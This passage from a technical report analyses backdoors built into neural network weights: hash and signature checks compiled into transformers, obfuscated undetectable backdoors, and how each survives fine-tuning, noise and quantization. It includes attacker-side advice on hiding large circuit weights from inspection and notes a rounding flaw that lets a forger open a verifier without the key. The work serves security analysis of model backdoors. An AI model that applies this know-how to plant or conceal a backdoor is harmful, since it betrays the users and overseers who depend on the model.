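of the original ones. The paper argues that the watermark therefore remains detectable after moderate fine-tuning that does not deliberately target it. The proof in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* also assumes bounded gradients.

A bound on how far training moves the weights proves that a hidden behaviour persists if there is also a proof that the behaviour survives every change up to that distance. Two earlier watermarks, by Bansal and colleagues in 2022 and Ren and colleagues in 2023, guarantee that accuracy on the owner's secret test inputs cannot fall below a certain level as long as the weights stay within a certain distance of their original values. For an exact circuit, a bound on total distance helps little. If the trainer caps gradients at length 1 and takes 10,000 steps of size 0.0001, the weights can move a distance of up to 1. That is negligible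 when spread over billions of weights, but it is also enough to reduce a single weight from 1 to 0.

Other proofs assume that the adversary can change only certain weights. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) proves that an adversary who changes only the biases in the last layer cannot remove its text watermark without degrading the model. Fine-tuning is not limited to those biases. *OpenStamp* (2026) fine-tuned watermarked copies of Llama-2-7B on web text with low-rank adapters, and all the watermarks tested, including one called Unremovable, became harder to detect as training went on.

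Another approach is to find a feature of the weights that gradient descent preserves even as the weights themselves change. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning*, proved that such a feature exists for convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. A filter can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and each frequency component measures how much of one wave the filter contains. If each channel of the layer's input has the same value at every position, training a K by K filter never changes the components whose waves complete a whole number of cycles, from 1 to K − 1, across the filter in at least one direction.

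When the input is constant, every position in the filter multiplies the same number, so all K² weights in a channel have the same gradient and move by the same amount. The differences between them stay fixed, and the selected components depend only on those differences, because a uniform shift cancels out over whole cycles. In a 3 by 3 filter, only the average of each channel can change. The other eight degrees of freedom stay fixed because, as with a silent verifier, the output does not depend on them for any input in the training data.

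Real inputs are not constant, and Tang and colleagues claim only approximate stability for inputs that vary slowly across the image. Their formula for a single training step includes a coefficient for how strongly each input frequency affects each component of the filter. For a constant input, this coefficient is zero at the protected frequencies. For the slowest non-constant wave on a 9 by 9 feature map, their illustrative size, it can be 45 per cent of the maximum, so the approximation can be loose. Stability then depends on such waves being weak in the input or on the training steps being small.

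The fingerprint survived fine-tuning in their experiments. They placed it in a separate module beside the main network and filtered out all but the lowest frequencies from the module's input. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, on CIFAR-100 images, then fine-tuned each on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-101. In all four cases, every component of the fingerprint had a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of at least 0.995 with the original.

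Weight decay does little harm to this fingerprint because it scales every weight in the filter, and therefore every frequency component, by the same factor, and the cosine comparison ignores overall size. But the fingerprint does not compute anything. The owner reads it from the weights, and no input triggers it. A backdoor needs weights that only triggered inputs use, and the filter in front of the fingerprint module removes the fine detail through which a triggered input could reach such weights.

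*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) applies a simpler version of the same idea to a language model. The owner takes a secret code, removes the part that lies along the gradient for one batch of text, and spreads the rest over randomly chosen weights in one layer as a watermark. A step along that gradient does not change the correlation between the code and the weights. The guarantee covers only that direction, and other batches have other gradients. The paper nevertheless reports that the watermark was robust to supervised fine-tuning. The calculation takes a tenth of a second on one A100 GPU.

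## Hash and signature checks built out of neurons

One wrong gate can make an exact check fail, so the check's chances of surviving a change to the weights depend on how many gates it has and how they are connected. Existing designs differ greatly in depth. A circuit for the SHA-3 hash function has about 146 layers, while one signature check needs only four.

### Logic from threshold gates

A threshold gate multiplies each input bit by a fixed weight, usually a small whole number, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches its threshold. A single gate is enough for each basic operation on bits x and y:

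- AND outputs 1 when x + y ≥ 2.
- OR outputs 1 when x + y ≥ 1.
- NOT outputs 1 when −x ≥ 0.

Every Boolean circuit can be reduced to these three operations, so a network of threshold gates can compute any hash function or signature check.

Hash functions also make heavy use of XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. No single gate can compute it. Suppose a gate with weights a and b and threshold t could. Two zeros must give 0, so t is greater than 0. Either bit alone must give 1, so a and b are each at least t. But then a + b is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the gate wrongly outputs 1 when both bits are 1.

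Two layers are enough. The first layer has a gate for "at least one" and a gate for "both", and the second layer subtracts one from the other:

| x | y | x + y ≥ 1 | x + y ≥ 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same method works for k bits. The first layer has k gates, which test whether at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to k of the bits are 1. If s bits are 1, the first s gates switch on. A single gate in the second layer adds their outputs with alternating signs, which gives 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. This is the XOR of all k bits. An 11-bit XOR therefore takes 12 gates in two layers, whereas a tree of two-bit XORs would take 30 gates in eight layers. But each first-layer gate reads 11 inputs, and a gate with more inputs tolerates less error in each weight.

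### The size of a SHA-3 circuit

Keccak, the function inside SHA-3, scrambles a block of 25w bits called the state, arranged as a 5 by 5 grid of words that are each w bits long. SHA-3 uses w = 64, which makes 1,600 bits, and 24 rounds of scrambling. In the circuits that Domunco and colleagues compiled with a program called Reifier, each round took six layers:

- Two layers replace every bit with the XOR of itself and ten other bits, from two nearby columns of the grid.
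- Three layers combine every bit a with two others in its row, b and c, into a XOR (c and not b).
- One layer XORs a constant into one of the words.

Each round also rotates the words and shuffles their positions, but this needs only different wiring and no gates. With an input layer and an output layer, the totals for a one-block message are

depth = 6 × rounds + 2

width = 11 × 25w

The widest layer is the first half of the 11-bit XOR, which has 11 gates for every bit of the state. For w = 64 the formula gives a width of 17,600.

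The deepest circuit they compiled had 24 rounds and, as the formula predicts, 146 layers. Its w was 16, so its state was a quarter the size of SHA-3's. The depth does not depend on w, so the full-size function should also need 146 layers. A few circuits were slightly shallower than predicted. For example, the circuit with w = 4 and 13 rounds had 79 layers instead of 80, because one constant was zero and the compiler left out the layer that would have added it.

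These layer widths imply about 28,800 gates per full-size round, or roughly 690,000 for all 24 rounds. The gates have about 5.5 million connections between them. If each layer stored a full weight matrix, the matrices would have nearly two billion entries in total, almost all zero. Fine-tuning or noise can turn any of those zeros into an unwanted connection.

Longer messages make the circuit much deeper. SHA3-256 processes its input in blocks of 1,088 bits, so a loan form of up to 135 bytes fits into one block. A 224 by 224 colour image needs 1,107 blocks, which must be processed one after another. Domunco and colleagues' formula for several blocks gives a depth of about 162,000 layers for the image.

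Hashing the blocks in parallel and combining the results in a tree reduces the depth to about 1,800 layers, but the widest layer then has 36 million gates. The toy tree in the experiments XORs pairs of branches, so swapping the two branches leaves the result unchanged. A secure version would have to join them in order.

### Fitting the circuit into a transformer

Current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token separately. Domunco and colleagues describe two ways to place a threshold circuit in a transformer.

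The simpler design does not use attention. It packs the whole input into one token and uses one feed-forward sublayer for each layer of the circuit. The token's vector must be at least as long as the circuit is wide, so full-size SHA-3 would need 146 layers and vectors of 17,600 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and DeepSeek-R1 has 61. Llama-3.1-405B, which is very deep for a published model, has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers. The compiled circuit would not fit in any of these models, even if it used the whole model.

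That comparison depends on the compiler, and Domunco and colleagues note that a different one could use fewer layers. For example, the alternating sum in an XOR is already exactly 0 or 1, so the next layer could read it directly, without another gate. If a compiler did this throughout, a round would need only two layers and the whole function about 50, fewer than DeepSeek-R1 has. But the omitted gates would have turned slightly wrong sums back into exact bits, so without them each remaining gate has to tolerate the errors of many more signals.

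The second design gives every gate its own token. Attention delivers the sum of each gate's inputs to that gate's token, and the feed-forward sublayer compares the sum with the threshold. The feed-forward sublayers can be narrow, but each token's vector needs a separate position for every gate in the circuit. Full-size SHA-3 would take roughly 690,000 tokens, each with a vector of about 690,000 numbers.

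This design also assumes idealised attention that gives each of a gate's inputs a weight of exactly 1. Real attention uses softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1, so a gate would receive the average of its inputs instead of their sum.

Domunco and colleagues trained no models and left building explicit transformers to later work. They checked the width formula only for w = 2 and w = 4, with one or two rounds, and they say nobody has yet confirmed the formulas for full SHA-3. They also mention that earlier researchers had compiled backdoors into transformers.

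### Moving the work into the signature

Goldwasser and colleagues state in Theorem 5.5 that a signature check needs only a fixed number of layers, c, whatever network it is added to. If the original network has depth d, the backdoored one has depth max(c, d), so a network that already has at least c layers gets no deeper.

With this method, the signer signs the message as usual, then runs the verification herself and records the output of every gate. This transcript becomes part of the new signature. The network then only has to check that the transcript is consistent, and it can check every gate at the same time.

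Suppose a tiny verifier computes (a AND b) XOR c and accepts if the result is 1. For a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the signer records g₁ = 1 for the AND and g₂ = 1 for the XOR. The network tests in parallel that g₁ equals a AND b, that g₂ equals g₁ XOR c, and that g₂ is 1. The second test does not have to wait for the first, because g₁ is already part of the input. If the recorded g₁ is false, the first test fails. A final AND gate accepts only if every test passes.

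The transcript does not make forgery easier. A valid transcript contains a valid signature under the original scheme, so anyone who could forge the transcript could forge the signature. Because verification is deterministic, each pair of message and signature has only one correct transcript.

However, the method makes the trigger much longer. Recording Keccak's state twice per round takes 2 × 1,600 × 24 = 76,800 bits for each block, 150 times the length of an Ed25519 signature. A 135-byte loan form would need 9,600 bytes of transcript for the hash alone, and the elliptic-curve arithmetic in Ed25519 would add many millions of bits. For the image, the hash transcript would be about 70 times as long as the image. An attacker who wants a small trigger therefore has to sign only a short part of the input, and anyone who sees the trigger can then change the unsigned part and reuse the trigger.

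The other drawback is the final AND, which has at least one input per recorded bit. At the weight-decay settings used earlier, an AND over 76,800 inputs would fail after one step.

Some signature schemes are simple enough to check in a few layers without a transcript. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a four-layer network for a scheme that Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert published in 2010. Its security rests on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A signature is valid if it satisfies a set of equations modulo a number q:

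1. The first layer multiplies every message bit by every signature bit, using AND gates.
2. Each unit in the second layer takes a weighted sum of these products, subtracts a target value to get z, and outputs sin(πz/q). This is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q, as the equation requires.
3. The third layer tests whether each of these outputs is close to zero.
4. The fourth layer is an AND over all the equations.

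The check's third layer can accept slightly wrong sums without letting forgeries through because, under the scheme's security assumption, a forger cannot find a signature that satisfies all the equations even approximately, up to an error of αq for some α below 1/2. However, mainstream language models don't use sine units, and Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that an inspector would fail to recognise the network.

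The attacker also can't replace a broken signature scheme in a model she has already released. A break like this is a real risk. HAWK's designers withdrew it in July 2026 after Anthropic's Claude found an attack on the scheme, which was also lattice-based and a candidate for a US standard.

### What precision makes possible

The complexity class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which can simulate threshold gates. According to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), adding majority gates is enough to compute all the standard arithmetic operations. Two layers of threshold gates can also compute the XOR of any number of bits, which mathematicians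 proved in the 1980s to be impossible for AC⁰ circuits.

For transformers with a fixed number of layers, the class depends on numerical precision. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) considers models that receive extra blank tokens as working space. If every number has a fixed number of bits, such models can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰. If the number of bits grows with the length of the input, they can solve exactly those in TC⁰. (Both results concern circuits that a simple program can write out.)

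The extra bits are needed for counting. When attention averages over m tokens, one more 1 among them changes the average by only 1/m, and registering that change takes about log₂ m bits. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that this logarithmic precision is enough to simulate any TC⁰ circuit, with two transformer layers for each layer of the circuit. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves that transformers stay within TC⁰ even at precision far higher than any practical computer uses.

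Keccak's gates need very little precision because none of them has to count past 11. The transcript method also needs little, since each of its tests involves a fixed number of bits and AC⁰ allows a large AND. Fixed precision is therefore enough in principle to verify any signature, provided the network does not compute the AND by adding up 76,800 ones. It can instead use attention to look for a failed test, since a single failure makes the AND false. Without a transcript, a chained hash gets deeper with every block, and nobody knows how to compute it for messages of arbitrary length in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

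These theorems describe what a transformer can compute with suitably chosen weights. They do not guarantee that a particular network still computes the same function after a user rounds or retrains its weights.

### Obfuscating the whole network

A verifier that sits beside a classifier is easy to recognise in the weights. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models*, hide it by scrambling the entire network. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting circuits. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. The attacker proceeds in four steps:

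1. She converts the trained network into a Boolean circuit that reads the first k binary digits of each input value.
2. She adds the backdoor to the circuit.
3. She obfuscates the result.
4. She converts the obfuscated circuit back into a network of ReLUs.

An honest company that wanted to protect its trade secrets could follow the same procedure without the second step. In the final version of *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, white-box undetectability means that nobody can efficiently distinguish the attacker's network from this company's.

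The backdoor activates when the low-order digits of the input contain both a secret seed s and a valid signature. The circuit stores G(s) instead of s, where G is a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches λ random bits into 2λ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones.

The proof of undetectability begins by replacing G(s) with a truly random string r, a change no efficient test can detect. G has at most 2^λ possible outputs, but there are 2^(2λ) strings of that length, so the chance that any seed produces r is at most 2^(−λ). Almost always, then, no input can open the backdoor, and the circuit computes the same function as the clean one. Obfuscation makes those two circuits indistinguishable, so the original backdoored circuit is also indistinguishable from the clean one.

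The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, while a binary digit jumps from 0 to 1, so when the circuit is converted back into a network, extracting digits goes wrong if an input value is very close to a jump. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this by running the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input, where n is the number of input values, and taking the median of the results. At least n + 2 copies are far enough from every jump, so the median is reliable.

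The colour image therefore needs 301,057 copies of the obfuscated circuit. Even with only eight bits per value, the proof relies on distances of about one part in 300 million, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to resolve. Like the three identical copies under a majority vote, these copies give little protection against an edit that damages them all in the same way.

Text has no low-order digits to hide a trigger in, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume the attacker can hide the seed in the wording of a prompt, for example in a pattern of spelling mistakes. This version has no signature check, so anyone who extracts the seed from one triggered prompt can use it in others.

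The paper makes no claim about later changes to the weights. Its main theorem for classifiers states that the attack runs efficiently, that the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and that a tiny change to the input moves the output close to the attacker's target. The first version's discussion of defences covers adding noise to the input and correcting typing errors in prompts, but not adding noise to the weights. The final version calls the constructions "purely theoretical" and leaves open whether practical, less rigorous forms of obfuscation could replace the one in the proof.

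The trigger may therefore not survive an edit, even though the backdoor stays undetectable. But the classifier is also part of the scrambled circuit, so an edit that breaks the check would probably spoil the ordinary answers too, and a user would probably notice serious damage.

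## How much weight error a verification circuit tolerates

A threshold gate outputs exactly 0 or 1, so an error in its weights changes the output only if it pushes the weighted sum across the threshold. But computing a hash requires hundreds of thousands of gates all to be correct, so each gate must fail extremely rarely.

### The margin of one gate

If the weights are whole numbers and the inputs are bits, the weighted sum is a whole number. A gate that tests whether the sum is at least 3 can therefore use a threshold of 2.5, so that the sum is always at least 1/2 away from the threshold. This distance of 1/2 is the gate margin. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a network of such gates computes exactly the right result as long as every sum is off by less than 1/2, regardless of the number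 of layers or the cause of the errors.

Suppose every weight picks up an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. An input of 0 cancels the error on its weight, so only the active inputs, those equal to 1, contribute. If k inputs are active, their errors add up to a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ√k. For a sum that lies 1/2 from the threshold, the gate fails with probability

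Q(0.5 / (σ√k))

where Q(u) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds u. Sums further from the threshold fail much less often. Noise on the threshold itself acts like one more active input, and the figures below leave it out.

The largest gates in Keccak are in its 11-bit XOR. With all 11 inputs active and σ = 0.05, the error in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.166. The margin is about three standard deviations, so the gate fails with probability 0.0013. At σ = 0.02, the margin is 7.5 standard deviations, and the failure probability drops to about 2 in 10¹⁴.

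### The cliff

The Keccak figures below are this report's own calculations, based on the formula above and the gate counts from Domunco and colleagues.

A full-size hash of one block has roughly 690,000 gates, but most of them are unlikely to fail. Each of the 24 rounds computes 1,600 XORs of 11 bits, or 38,400 in total. If s of the 11 bits are 1, the gates that test for "at least s" and "at least s + 1" are 1/2 from their thresholds, while the gates that test for other counts are at least 3/2 away. The gate that combines the results is always 1/2 away, because its sum is either 0 or 1. Each XOR therefore has three vulnerable gates, with s active inputs each, and the whole hash has about 115,000. The remaining gates either have the wider margin or read at most two inputs, and they almost never fail at these noise levels.

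Keccak's intermediate bits behave like coin flips, so the number of active inputs, s, is most often 5 or 6 and reaches 11 in only about one of every 2,048 XORs. Averaging the failure probability over s and multiplying by the number of vulnerable gates gives the expected number of wrong gates, E. If the gates fail independently, the chance that none is wrong is about e⁻ᴱ.

| Weight noise σ | Expected wrong gates | Chance of a correct hash |
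|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 in 10¹² | Practically certain |
| 0.03 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| 0.035 | 0.008 | 99% |
| 0.04 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 0.045 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 5.9 | 0.3% |
| 0.06 | 53 | About 1 in 10²³ |

The drop is steep because Q shrinks roughly as e^(−u²/2), and u is inversely proportional to σ. Reducing σ from 0.05 to 0.035 doubles the exponent. At σ = 0.05, if the errors are static, about one valid signature in 360 would still pass through a given damaged copy.

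Norton measured a similarly sharp rise in failures in a small computer built from 41,967 threshold gates. The experiment added transient noise to the gates' sums, not their weights. At a noise standard deviation of 0.06, none of 256 copies made an error in 3,000 steps. Over runs of up to 4,000 steps, 7 copies failed at 0.08, 202 at 0.09 and all 256 at 0.10. In a Keccak gate with six active inputs, weight noise of 0.04 disturbs the sum about as much as noise of 0.10 added directly to it.

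### Noise on the zero weights

The table applies when noise affects only a gate's own connections. If noise also turns the layer's zero weights into small connections, k becomes the number of active units in the whole layer, which can exceed 11.

This number is large for Keccak. The second XOR layer takes input from 17,600 gates, about half of which are on, so the error in each sum has a standard deviation of σ√8,800, or 94σ. This lowers the noise level at which the hash fails by a factor of more than 30. The hash is almost always correct at σ = 0.001, succeeds a little less than half the time at 0.0013 and almost always fails at 0.0015. If the circuit shares its layers with the host model's own units, their activity also adds error to the sums.

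Norton's machine is less exposed to weight errors because few of its bits are on at any time. In a 10,000-step run, no gate had more than 349 active inputs on its zero weights, and random errors of up to 0.0039 on those weights caused no mistakes. A hash cannot be sparse in this way because its intermediate bits have to look random.

An attacker could avoid the leak by using an architecture that has no weights for the missing connections. In a standard transformer, the circuit would abruptly fail at a lower level of weight error.

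### One wrong bit spoils the hash

One wrong bit early in a hash computation ends up changing about half of the digest, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect.

In Keccak, the step with the 11-bit XOR copies each wrong bit into 11 positions. The next step combines every bit with two others in its row. A wrong bit always corrupts its own position and corrupts each of two neighbouring positions half the time, which makes two wrong bits on average. A single failed XOR therefore leaves about 2 wrong bits at the end of its round, about 44 a round later and roughly 550 after another round. From the following round onwards, half of the 1,600 bits are wrong, which is no better than guessing. Only errors near the end can be harmless. The digest takes only 256 bits of the final state, so at least four-fifths of single errors in the last round don't affect it.

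Weight error usually disables the trigger rather than opening the backdoor at random. For example, a verifier might compare all 256 bits of a digest with a stored value, using an AND gate with a threshold of 255.5. After an avalanche, about 128 bits match by chance, so the gate's sum falls short by more than 127. At σ = 0.05 the noise in that sum is only about 0.6, so there is no realistic chance of a false acceptance. With a valid signature and an undamaged hash, the sum is 256, which is only 1/2 above the threshold, so the margin against rejecting a good signature is over 250 times smaller than the margin against accepting a bad one.

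This gate would reject good signatures well before the hash began to fail. With 256 active inputs, the error in its sum has a standard deviation of 16σ, so at σ = 0.02 the gate fails about 6 per cent of the time. Norton suggests splitting such wide gates into trees of eight-input gates, which adds two layers. After that change, the XORs are again the weakest part of the circuit.

### Errors that grow with depth

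A true threshold gate outputs an exact bit even when its input sum is slightly wrong. Forcing signals back to 0 or 1 like this is called restoration, and it stops small errors from building up from layer to layer. Depth therefore does little harm in the calculations above, although a circuit 146 layers deep has more gates that can fail than a shallow one.

A ReLU does not restore anything. As Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, show in a study of bit flips in memory, a ReLU that is switched on passes a positive error through unchanged, while a step function hides every error that does not carry its input across the step. They model a deep network by assuming that each layer multiplies the incoming error by a gain λ and adds new error with mean square ν. After L layers, the mean squared error is

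ν × (1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾)

If λ is below 1, the error levels off. If λ is 1, the typical error after 146 layers is about 12 times that of one layer. If λ is 1.1, it is more than two million times that of one layer.

A ReLU version of Keccak without restoration would have a much higher gain than that. The simplest way to compute an XOR with ReLUs is to add the bits and apply a zigzag function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the sum increases. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so it passes on the full error of the sum. For 11 inputs with independent errors, the error of the sum is √11, or 3.3, times the error of one input. An initial error of one ten-millionth, about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, would exceed 1/2 after 13 of the 24 rounds.

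Subtracting one ReLU from another gives a ramp that is flat at both ends. The flat parts restore signals, but they stay flat only if the two ReLUs cancel exactly. For example, when six inputs are on in an "at least 1" gate whose ramp has slope 4, the two ReLUs output 22.5 and 21.5, and their difference is the desired 1. Noise on the two outgoing weights adds an error of about 31σ to that difference. At σ = 0.02 the error is typically 0.6, which exceeds the next gate's margin, although a true threshold gate would almost never fail at that noise level.

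SwiGLU layers, which Domunco and colleagues use, do not have perfectly flat regions even with exact weights. Their activation function turns an input of 10 into 9.9995. Later gates can absorb errors of that size, but the cancellation problem remains. The table therefore gives an upper limit on the tolerance of a circuit inside a current language model, and the actual tolerance could be ten or more times lower.

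### Larger weights and visibility

Multiplying a gate's weights and threshold by the same factor r leaves its function unchanged but makes its margin r times wider. Doubling every weight in the circuit moves the cliff from about σ = 0.04 to 0.08. Since the noise does not grow with the weights, an attacker can buy as much margin as she likes. (This does not help against weight decay, which shrinks large and small weights in the same proportion.)

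The drawback is that large weights stand out. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) gives an idea of how large ordinary weights are. When a trainer stores weights in bfloat16, any weight larger than 512 times the learning rate stays fixed, because rounding cancels its updates. With a learning rate of 0.00005, that limit is 0.026. At most 46 per cent of the weights in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B stayed fixed at that rate, so more than half must be smaller than 0.026.

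Next to those, a circuit with weights of 1 and −1 stands out. Its 5.5 million connections would form two sharp spikes in a histogram of the weights, about 40 times further out than a typical value. An attacker could hide the spikes by dividing everything by 40, but the cliff would then fall to about 0.001 for noise on the gate's own connections and to about 0.00003 for noise on every weight. If the gates were made of ReLUs, she would also have to restore the size of the signals somewhere else, because a ReLU's output shrinks with its weights. She could instead copy each signal and spread one large weight over many small ones, but this would make the circuit bigger.

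A careful inspector could recognise the wiring of a hash circuit at any scale. Small weights only protect the attacker from cheap checks.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instructions with example answers, for three passes over the data, and then trained the result on pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The first update had a length of 10.4 and the second 1.37. The measured matrices have about 358 million entries, so dividing each length by the square root of that number gives the root-mean-square change per weight. Shiromani instead reports changes in published 7- and 8-billion-parameter models as a share of the length of all their weights. The last two rows of the table convert those shares to changes per weight, assuming a typical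 weight of 0.02.

| Training | Reported change | Change per weight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Length 10.4 | 0.00055 | Altaf |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Length 1.37 | 0.00007 | Altaf |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo-3-7B | 15–16% | About 0.003 | Shiromani |
| DPO and reinforcement learning, 7–8B models | 0.01–0.15% | 0.000002–0.00003 | Shiromani |

A circuit with weights of 1 begins to fail at a weight change of 0.035 if only its own connections change, and every fine-tuning change is at most a tenth of that. If the zero weights change too, the limit drops to about 0.001. The changes from DPO and reinforcement learning are well below this limit, the change from the small supervised run is about half of it, and the change from the large supervised stage of Olmo-3-7B exceeds it. A circuit with weights shrunk to 0.025 has a limit of 0.00003 and would fail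 in most of these cases. That limit is below both of Altaf's values and at the upper end of Shiromani's range for DPO and reinforcement learning.

Lighter training moves the weights less. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports a shift of order 0.00003 in two models with 120 billion parameters, and the parts of one model stored in 4 bits did not move at all. In *TopoTuner* (2026), full fine-tuning of three models on school mathematics problems changed weights by an average of 13 to 26 per cent of their own size. Weights close to zero probably dominate that average, because a tiny absolute change is a large relative one for them, so it does not mean that a weight of 1 would fall to 0.8.

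The large weights in a circuit may well move less than average. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) found that large gradients during fine-tuning tend to fall on small weights. With bfloat16 storage, Shiromani's limit of 512 times the learning rate would also keep a weight of 1 fixed at any learning rate below about 0.002, far above the rates in these experiments. Neither effect protects the zeros, because they are the smallest weights and floating-point formats can represent very small changes to them. The leak through unused connections is therefore the greater danger.

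### Correlated changes

All these comparisons treat fine-tuning as independent noise, which it is not. If k weights all change by δ in the same direction, the sum shifts by kδ, rather than the δ√k typical of independent changes. Bacellar and colleagues draw the same distinction for bit flips, where the squared error grows with k if the errors are independent and with k² if they share a bias.

Correlation between weight changes makes little difference for a gate's own 11 connections, because no combination of changes smaller than 0.5/11, or 0.045 per weight, can break the gate. For the 8,800 active inputs of a full layer, the limit is 0.000057, slightly less than the average change in Altaf's DPO run.

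Altaf's measurements show that real updates are correlated. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of patterns, each of which changes all the rows by multiples of the same vector. In the supervised update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest pattern accounted for 4.2 per cent of the squared change on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for random noise. If a pattern of that strength moved all of a gate's incoming weights by the same amount, each weight would move by √0.042, or about 0.2, times the average change of 0.00055. Over 8,800 active inputs, this would shift the sum by 1.0, twice the margin. Independent changes of the same overall size would shift it by 0.05.

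This is a worst case, and a verifier that receives exactly zero gradient avoids it.

Correlation between gate failures also matters, because the e⁻ᴱ formula assumes that failures are spread evenly over all copies of the model. If they cluster, some copies can have thousands of wrong gates and others none, even though the average is the same. A fine-tuned copy may then keep a perfect backdoor at a noise level where the table predicts almost certain failure, or lose it at a level that looks safe.

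Adding random noise to a model does not reproduce the effect of fine-tuning. Altaf gave the base version of Qwen3-0.6B a random update that matched the size of its real post-training update in every matrix. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 59.5 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent, whereas the model with the real update scored 64.5 per cent. An attacker who wants to know whether her circuit will survive fine-tuning therefore has to fine-tune copies of the model on data like the user's, and the result is only as reliable as her guess about that data.

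## Quantization, pruning and low-precision arithmetic

The common rounding methods are public, so an attacker can choose weights that a particular format stores exactly. The backdoor circuit may still fail, because how a weight is rounded often depends on the weights around it, and because the hardware also rounds sums.

### The integers each format holds exactly

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent sets the number's size, and the mantissa holds its digits. The leading digit of a binary number is almost always 1, so the format does not store it, and m stored mantissa bits give m + 1 digits. That is enough to represent every whole number up to 2ᵐ⁺¹ exactly. The next whole number needs one more digit, so the format rounds it to a neighbour.

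*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) defines two 8-bit formats, E4M3 for weights and activations (the outputs of units) and E5M2 for gradients. The digits after E and M give the number of exponent and mantissa bits.

| Format | Stored mantissa bits | Every integer up to | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 2 | 8 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 3 | 16 | 448 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 256 | About 3 × 10³⁸ |
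| FP16 | 10 | 2,048 | 65,504 |
| FP32 | 23 | 16,777,216 | About 3 × 10³⁸ |

The sums in Keccak's gates never exceed 11, so E4M3 can represent them exactly. But it can't represent all the thresholds exactly if they lie halfway between whole numbers, as they must to give each gate a margin of 1/2. E4M3 rounds 8.5 to 8, so a gate that should require nine active inputs turns on at eight. About one in 12 of the 11-bit XORs has exactly eight 1s, so every hash would be wrong. Quantization software usually avoids this problem by keeping thresholds at higher precision.

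### Weights, activations and sums

A model can use different precision for its stored weights, its activations and the running totals inside each unit. "4-bit model" often means that only the stored weights are 4-bit. In such a model, the software expands each weight to 16 bits before multiplying, and the graphics processor (GPU) typically adds up the products in FP32 and rounds the total to 16 bits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LayerCast, a method for reproducible results that stores weights in 16 bits but does all the arithmetic in FP32. Newer 8-bit and 4-bit methods round the activations as well as the weights.

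The precision of the total matters most for the wide AND gate at the end of a signature check, which adds up 76,800 test results in the transcript method. FP32 holds the total exactly, so 76,799 and 76,800 passes give different totals. A bfloat16 total that grows by one at a time stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256, and the circuit then rejects every signature.

If the hardware computes the total exactly but rounds it to bfloat16 before comparing it with the threshold, anyone who understands the circuit can activate the backdoor without the key. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 512 apart at this size, so a total with up to 256 failed tests still rounds to 76,800, and the gate accepts it. A forger can make up a signature, run the verification correctly and record every gate's true output. Every test then passes except the one that requires the final answer to be "accept", and the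 rounding hides that failure. The attacker's own trigger still works, and clean accuracy does not change because ordinary inputs fail thousands of tests.

Comparing a 256-bit digest with a stored value is safer. In bfloat16, 255 and 256 matching bits give different totals. E4M3 rounds totals from 248 to 255 up to 256, so the gate would accept a digest with up to eight wrong bits. Finding an input with such a digest would still take about 2²⁰⁷ attempts.

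Totals above a format's largest value can give different results on different systems. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, converted 1,000 to E4M3 under two permitted conventions and got 448, the format's largest value, under the first and "not a number" under the second. Without rescaling, the 76,800-input gate would accept almost any input under the first convention, because the total and the threshold would both become 448. Under the second, it would produce an error value.

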